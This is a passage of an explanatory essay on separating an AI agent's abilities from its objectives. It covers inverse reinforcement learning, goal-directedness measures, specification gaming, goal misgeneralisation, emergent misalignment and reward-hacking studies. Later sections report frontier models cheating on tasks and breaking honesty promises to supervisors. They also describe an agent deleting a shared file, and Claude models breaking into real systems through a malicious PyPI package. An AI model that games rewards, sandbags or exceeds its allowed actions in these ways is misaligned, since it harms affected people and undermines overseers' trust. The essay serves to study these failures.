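### Scoring resources instead of products

A clip maker and a staple maker both need energy and steel, so one could score agents on how well they achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring these resources. If both makers learned to run on nuclear power, they would get similar scores, and what they did with the power would reveal their goals. This approach first measures agents' general effectiveness and then looks for the remaining differences between equally effective agents, whereas the usual analysis starts by assuming that an agent has a utility function and asks how well the agent maximises it.

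Some goals give an agent little use for resources. An impatient agent may be right not to spend a day making a tool, but it will then have fewer tools to show a tester. The problem is worse in a one-question quiz, where there may be nothing to acquire. A system that knows the answer and deliberately gives a wrong one looks the same as one that doesn't know.

Counting energy instead of staples makes the test fairer to agents with large, long-term goals, but the test still favors some goals over others. An agent that hoards energy for its own sake could beat a paperclip maker that collects only what it needs, and an agent that refuses to take other people's steel would lose points for refusing.

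### Comparing what agents know

In one special case, agents can be compared for every objective at once. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as useful as a second, whatever the user's goals and prior beliefs, if and only if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

Suppose a closed drum holds either clip wire or staple wire. One machine's sensor identifies the wire correctly 90% of the time, whichever it is, and another's 70%. Reversing a quarter of the better sensor's answers at random makes it right in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases. Its owner can therefore imitate the worse sensor and do equally well, whether the goal is to get clip wire, get staple wire or send customers the wrong drum. The harder half of the theorem is that when noise can't turn either of two sources into the other, each is better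 for some objective.

In many pairs of agents, neither can imitate the other. An example is a pair of metal detectors, one that recognises only steel and one that recognises only copper, used on a drum that might hold steel, brass or copper. Which detector is more useful depends on what the buyer needs. A ranking that doesn't depend on a chosen objective has to leave such pairs unranked.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the user uses the information as well as possible, so it compares sensors but not skill at planning. The clip maker, the splitter and the order-taker could all have the same sensor, and the theorem would then not distinguish them. The theorem is even harder to apply to a mind that someone else built, because the tester has to find out what the agent knows, and an agent with its own goals may have no reason to reveal it.

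### Working out what an agent wants

Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to score an agent on a goal inferred from what it does, though that might seem fairer than using the test's goal. The inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows how to find every reward that makes an observed policy optimal. There are a great many, and a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. The clip maker's behaviour also fits a reward of 1 per clip, a reward of 1 per clip minus 1 per staple, and a reward for keeping the clip machine's motor running.

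Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but the reward that best separates the policies need not be the one the agent has. Scoring an agent on a goal chosen to make its behaviour optimal would also be pointless, because every agent would get full marks.

An agent's mistakes can help narrow down what its goals might be. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known rule, then how often it makes each mistake shows how much the agent cares about avoiding it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If the agent follows such a rule, and the environment and the discount factor are known, then two rewards that produce the same choices can differ only by what researchers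 call shaping. Ignoring discounting, one example of shaping is a bonus of 5 for entering the workshop and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The two cancel over any round trip, so they don't affect which trips are worth making.

That is a big improvement, but it depends on knowing how the agent goes wrong. People go wrong in systematic ways that a simple rule doesn't capture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what an observer can infer without knowing how the agent plans. They treat an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. At least three combinations explain the clip maker:

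| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | Chooses whatever best serves its goal |
| As few clips as possible | Chooses whatever worst serves its goal |
| Nothing | Makes clips regardless |

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments often removes ordinary ambiguity about its reward, but it may not remove this kind. An agent that wants paperclips and plans perfectly does the same thing in every environment as one that hates paperclips and always chooses the worst plan for its goal. An observer who scores the agent by its own goal could therefore rate it as either the best possible planner or the worst.

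Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity barely distinguishes the competent clip lover from the incompetent clip hater. The two explanations differ by only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so they have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. They also prove that explanations such as "wants nothing and acts this way regardless" are among the simplest available. Both results assume a reasonable reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the explanation people would accept is much more complicated, because it would have to specify every human bias and its strength.

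The ambiguity would matter to a machine trying to help someone. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward that fitted all the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions.

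The argument is convincing when behaviour is the only evidence. A programmer who wrote a planner with a separate utility function can read that function to see which explanation is right. Nobody can yet read a mouse's brain or a large neural network in this way. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), methods that try to recover the reward behind a language model's training face the same ambiguity. The paper proposes treating failures as constraints on the reward instead of as noise, which it says provably reduces the ambiguity.

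### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

Some researchers instead measure how much an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two predictions of what the agent will do. The first assumes that the agent chooses at random. The second assumes that it pursues a particular goal, with a level of competence chosen to fit its behaviour as closely as possible, and otherwise acts as randomly as that competence allows. The score is the average gain, from the first prediction to the second, in the logarithm of the probability given to each choice.

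In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and one direction leads to cheese. Random choice gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the avoider's score negative, the same choice Alexander and Hutter leave open.

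The score measures how much evidence there is that an agent has a goal, so it also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. In a small simulated world with a cliff, enlarging the target area lowered an optimal agent's score because more policies then did well. The tester must also choose what the goal might be about. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to the agent's own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If the tester leaves out something the agent's goal depends on, the agent's score may be misleadingly low.

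In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) divide the probability of getting a policy by sampling near-optimal policies for random rewards by the probability of getting it by picking policies at random. If those probabilities were 1/4 and 1/16, the ratio would be 4. This method avoids guessing the agent's goal, but the ratio depends on how likely each reward is, so the evaluator must still choose how to weight the rewards.

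Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't may behave identically. Even if there is cheese, the mouse could be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. If one of two mice walks away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the animal. That is fair, and MacDermott and colleagues likewise present their score as a measure of evidence. An experimenter can rule out some explanations by swapping the cheese for bread, but only those that somebody has thought to test. A model that keeps predicting the mouse correctly in new mazes is still useful, even if another model predicts it equally well.

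Another approach tries to separate willingness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result).

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower and a model could build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17.4 cm, its score is (17.4 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.8. A less capable model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

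One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. The study estimated what a model was able to do by giving it parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block.

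Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked roughly the same across tasks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its score was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight.

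This score can describe the clip maker better than a staple count can. If the clip maker could make 100 staples but makes none, it has the ability and doesn't use it. But the tester has to get it to make staples once to find that out. Everitt and colleagues assume that short, separate tasks bring out a model's full ability, so an agent that held back equally on those tasks and on the whole task would appear to be doing its best.

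They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could then mean the model is pursuing one of those goals instead, as an animal may save its energy rather than work for food.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, navigate simulated mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The model might have acquired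 a goal of collecting keys or misunderstood what this key was for, and its route alone doesn't show which.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A step that is wrong in the real maze may therefore be sensible on the model's map, which would point to a false belief rather than a different goal. This evidence is only suggestive, because a probe can find information that the model holds but doesn't use.

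Other tests measure whether a system keeps its goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of the test grades a system's sense of purpose. Level 0 is for a system with no goal, level 1 for one that can state its goal but is easily diverted, and level 2 for one that keeps its goal within a single conversation or over a short period. An adversary also tries to redirect the system, so the tester has to decide which requests are adversarial. Suppose one system's goal is to make clips and another's is to fill whatever orders it receives. If the tester treats a request to switch from clips to staples as adversarial, the clip maker will seem more purposeful, even though the order-taker keeps its own goal just as firmly.

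## What trained AI systems show about ability and objective, 2016 to 2026

A programmer can write a goal directly into a planner, but nobody does this with a neural network. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until its outputs get more reward or match a set of examples. The same adjustments produce its skills and whatever it tends to pursue, so ability and objective usually change together. To find out which one explains a change in behaviour, an experimenter has to hold one steady while varying the other, and few studies do this completely.

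### A boat and a coin

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

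This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what its author intended. OpenAI had no more or less able agent for comparison, but DeepMind (2020) explains that the behaviour arose because the points for targets changed the optimal policy. The boat gained points with every lap of the lagoon, whereas a bonus that cancels over a round trip would have added nothing.

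Training with a correct reward can also produce unintended behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places without retraining the agent. The agent still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

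An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent gets the coin by accident, got it in 55.50%. The difference of less than four points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. An observer trying to infer a goal from behaviour faces the same ambiguity. More varied training levels reduce this ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an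 agent to find them anywhere.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race | Get the coin |
| What the reward counted | Targets hit | Getting the coin |
| What the agent did | Circled in a lagoon | Ran to the end of the level |
| Its score on the written reward | Higher than people's | Low once the coin had moved |
| What would help | A different reward | More varied training levels |

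The fourth row shows how the two failures differ. The boat did very well on the objective it was given, but its designers had written that objective wrongly. The CoinRun agent's objective was written correctly, but the agent did badly on it because it had learned a different one, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

It can be unclear which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the designers cared more about shape than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which mattered.

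In another maze, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn rewards in training, and the agent kept pursuing that goal even when extra keys were no use.

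An agent can also score badly in a new setting simply because it lacks the ability to do well there. Langosco and colleagues tested which of two hypotheses better predicted an agent's route through a small grid, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at 0.9999 for one that went to where the goal used to be, and at 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a grid and very hard for most other environments.

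### More ability under a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately varied how able the agents were, which the experiments above did not do. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and also scored them by a "true" reward that represented what a designer would want. In the main comparisons, they kept the flawed reward the same and made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

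Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly.

One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the flawed one measured average speed. The networks controlled some of the cars. Smaller networks let these cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that the motorway traffic didn't have to slow down. This can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, everyone travels at 50 km/h. If it stops, the others travel at 60 km/h and the average for all 20 is 57. On a 10 km journey, merging takes everyone 12 minutes. Stopping saves 19 drivers two minutes each, but once the last driver has waited for an hour, the average journey is at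 least 12.5 minutes and still rising.

A larger network isn't always a more able agent, so Pan and colleagues tried other ways of increasing ability. In Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky flying too lightly, longer training first improved the true reward, then reduced it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward and left the flawed one about the same. Giving the COVID agent better information through more virus testing slightly lowered the true reward and had no clear effect on the flawed one.

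Greater ability was not always harmful. One Riverraid reward paid the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points at checkpoints, so they scored higher on both rewards. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay indefinitely without shooting. The kind of flaw in the reward seems to have mattered, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. With three of the four rewards that gave the right considerations the wrong weights, the true reward did not drop as networks grew. It did drop with four of the five that replaced a consideration, left one out or monitored only part of the road.

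These experiments are the best evidence here that ability alone can change behaviour, because the small and large networks had the same reward. They also show that a weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that its reward is right, since the cars merged under a bad reward until the network was large enough to find a behaviour that scored higher.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also change what a model learns while keeping its size and design the same. One way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on code that contained security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting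 violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity. This broad effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational. The educational control is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, but in a setting where someone had a good reason to want it. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Among the models tested, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

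Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice, by rewarding them for cheating, and even by training them on examples that each look harmless, such as statements of aesthetic preference. Measuring how often such models misbehave is harder. Most studies ask between a handful and about fifty questions, and use another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Two judges that score a coherent answer's alignment at 28 and 32 barely disagree, but only the score of 28 adds to the misalignment rate.

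That kind of score also doesn't show whether the model's ability changed. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug may have become more willing to do harm, or it may have lost some medical knowledge. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to distinguish these possibilities. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then measured capability, coherence, refusals and eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. None of the 3,202 test items covered the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on insecure code wasn't tested on writing malware.

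For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost none of the effect, so the bad answers caused it, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning in general. They trained each combination only once, so chance may have affected individual results. They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Earlier work had similarly noticed that training on insecure code tended to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

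Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread so far. One proposal is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model had already learned, and another is that the model picks up the intent implied by its training examples. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the effect is ordinary generalisation, and how badly a model behaves on a prompt depends strongly on how closely its internal activity resembles its activity on the training data.

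*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical and calls the phenomenon brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. A change that depends on the length of the examples doesn't look much like one final goal replacing another. Still, the controls show that the same amount of training on the same prompts can lead to very different behaviour.

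### Similar ability, different conduct

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes close to the ideal comparison. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a better score. EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of such exploits and tested them on 13 new types. The models were about equally able to cheat, since both found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the tasks and Qwen fewer than 5%. The models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't identify which part of their training was responsible.

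A test like this only works when the cheating is visible. A model whose objective is the grader's approval will behave identically to one whose objective is to do the job properly, as long as the grader rewards doing the job properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies started with the same abilities, so a difference in their behaviour would show how strongly the grader's preferences influenced the model.

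Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
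|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training meant to raise ability therefore also changed what the model pursued.

In the earlier version of the promise test, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below normal, perhaps because they all discussed honesty a great deal. This complicates the result, but a separate experiment suggests the same conclusion. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

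### Cheating rates at the frontier

Tests of the strongest models use more realistic tasks but are much less controlled. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that loopholes in tests matter more now because models are better at solving problems and may have learned during training to exploit loopholes. It is hard to separate these two causes in any one result.

In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all five models it examined on cybersecurity tasks, though it had not prompted them to cheat. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These rates are lower bounds because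 another language model reviewed the records and may have missed some cases.

The three OpenAI models show no steady trend from one release to the next, and with 475 runs each, the differences between them could be due to chance. AISI believes cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on its capability. Misunderstanding the rules can't explain all of the cheating, since The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

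The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. One agent failed because it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and then finished without a report.

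| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 (several models) | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a likely range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order near the top is therefore uncertain, but imprecision can't explain the gap between the first three rows and the last two.

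The models in the table differ in ability, and the test doesn't hold ability or objective constant, so the results don't establish that developers have given the models different objectives. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The newer model may have understood better what its users wanted, or Anthropic may have trained it differently, or both. The deleted file is ambiguous in the same way, since an agent might delete it because it didn't realise that another team needed it, or because it cared only about the free space.

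The results are evidence against the idea that stronger models inevitably cheat more, since some of the strongest models had the lowest cheating rates. They also don't reflect a single trait of good behaviour. The newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists attack success rates of 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon.

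### Test tasks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

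In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

That could have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have interfered with its task. Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often,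 but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, but it found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. The models behaved like a delivery robot whose score counts delivery time but not broken parcels.

Better information helped in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same incident, it continued the attack most of the time, so this is not a clean example of equally able models behaving differently.

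The replications are stronger evidence because they repeat the same situation many times. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause for the difference, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports an explanation based on training. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

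Ability still affected how much harm the models could do. A weaker model with the same disregard for consequences might never have registered an account and published the package. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that harm could grow with ability even if models cheat no more often. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 5% of its tasks. If the success rate of those attempts rises from 10% to 80%, the model goes from succeeding in 0.5% of its tasks to succeeding in 4%, even though it tries no more often.

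### What an objective can mean when it is learned

These results support a limited version of the claim that an AI system's objective, and not its capability alone, settles how it behaves. They don't allow anyone to divide the credit between the two. Here is an invented example in the spirit of Pan and colleagues' experiments, with scores out of 10 on what the designers wanted:

| | Less able agent | More able agent |
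|---|---|---|
| Trained on a correct reward | 5 | 9 |
| Trained on a flawed reward | 4 | 2 |

Extra ability adds 4 points in the first row and removes 2 in the second. Correcting the reward adds 1 point for the less able agent and 7 for the more able one. The effect of each change depends on the other, so there is no general answer here to whether ability or the objective matters more. But the objective makes a bigger difference to the more able agent, which is the practical reason to worry about the objective as systems improve.

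Ability also limits which objectives a system can acquire. A model can't aim for a grader's approval unless it can work out what the grader is likely to approve of. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting only if its skills still work there. A less skilled CoinRun agent, for example, would have fallen into the lava instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

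The word "objective" is less precise for a trained network than for a planner with a written utility function. The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, one that chose its actions and one that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest at the wall where the coin had always been, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, away from where its reward estimates were highest. The part that estimated reward had learned to assign high value to the wall, the part that chose actions had learned to go right, and neither had learned to get the coin. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, since a model's reasoning might involve graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

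Saying that a trained system has a certain objective therefore summarises how it behaves in some range of situations and predicts how it will behave in others. That prediction can fail, as it did when the coin moved. Changing the objective can also damage the system's skills, as it did for the robot that had learned a number for each place.

The remedy that worked for CoinRun may not work for every learned objective. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels was enough because running right and getting the coin earned different rewards in those levels. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove reward-seeking in the same way. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward in every new training task, including those added to expose reward-seeking.

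## Definitions of general intelligence for today's models, 2019 to 2026

Developers decide how much to train a model and on what, so a high test score may reflect their effort more than the model's ability to learn. To correct for this, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to what it already knows and how much experience it needs. This is one of several definitions that people now use to judge whether a machine has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means intelligence as broad as a person's.

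### Skill, knowledge and practice

A company can make a system good at almost any one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough examples. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, calls this buying skill, and argues that it hides how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet's formula therefore divides by the help a system has had. Leaving out some details, it is

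intelligence = average over tasks of w × D / (P + E).

D is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how much of a task's solution the training examples leave the learner to work out. P is how much of the solution the learner had at the start, and E is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Like K, these three depend on program lengths, so nobody can compute them exactly. w is the value the tester places on the task.

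Suppose a novice and a specialist reach the same skill on a task with D = 0.6 and w = 1. The novice starts with P = 0.1 and needs E = 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The specialist starts with P = 0.5 and needs E = 0.1, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The specialist practises less but is rated half as intelligent because it already had half of the answer.

The specialist would probably do better at this task on Legg and Hutter's measure, since it would start earning reward sooner. Their measure counts reward regardless of where the agent's knowledge came from. It also sums over every computable environment, whereas Chollet wants testers to state which tasks they have in mind. His own tests assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, so that people and machines start with roughly the same knowledge.

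A ratio like this could favour a system that learned almost nothing, provided it had almost no help. Chollet avoids this by giving a system credit only once it reaches a fixed level of skill. But the tester still chooses the tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition does not take into account whether a system can set its own goals. An able learner that set out to learn something other than the chosen tasks would score badly under this definition too.

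### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, and in the 2024 competition a method that kept training the model during the test reached 53.5%. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

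Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a trial in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received them as grids of numbers, with no mention of the test's name or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, so it had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. Chollet's definition counts such training as help, which makes the same score less impressive.

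ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Apart from explaining how to reply, the models' instructions contain only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win".

The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the model's. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last provides a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score, like universal intelligence, does not depend on how much computation the model uses.

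According to *ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve 100% of the games, though this doesn't mean that every person can. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level comes from a middling performer among those who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck.

The participants received $115 to $140 for a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some gave up on hard games and rushed through easier ones. The testers excluded those sessions and thought the participants had misunderstood the incentives. But skipping hard games is a sensible way to collect $5 bonuses, so some participants may have had a different objective from the one the testers intended.

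### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed that the company's scores tripled when the software around the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

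OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores:

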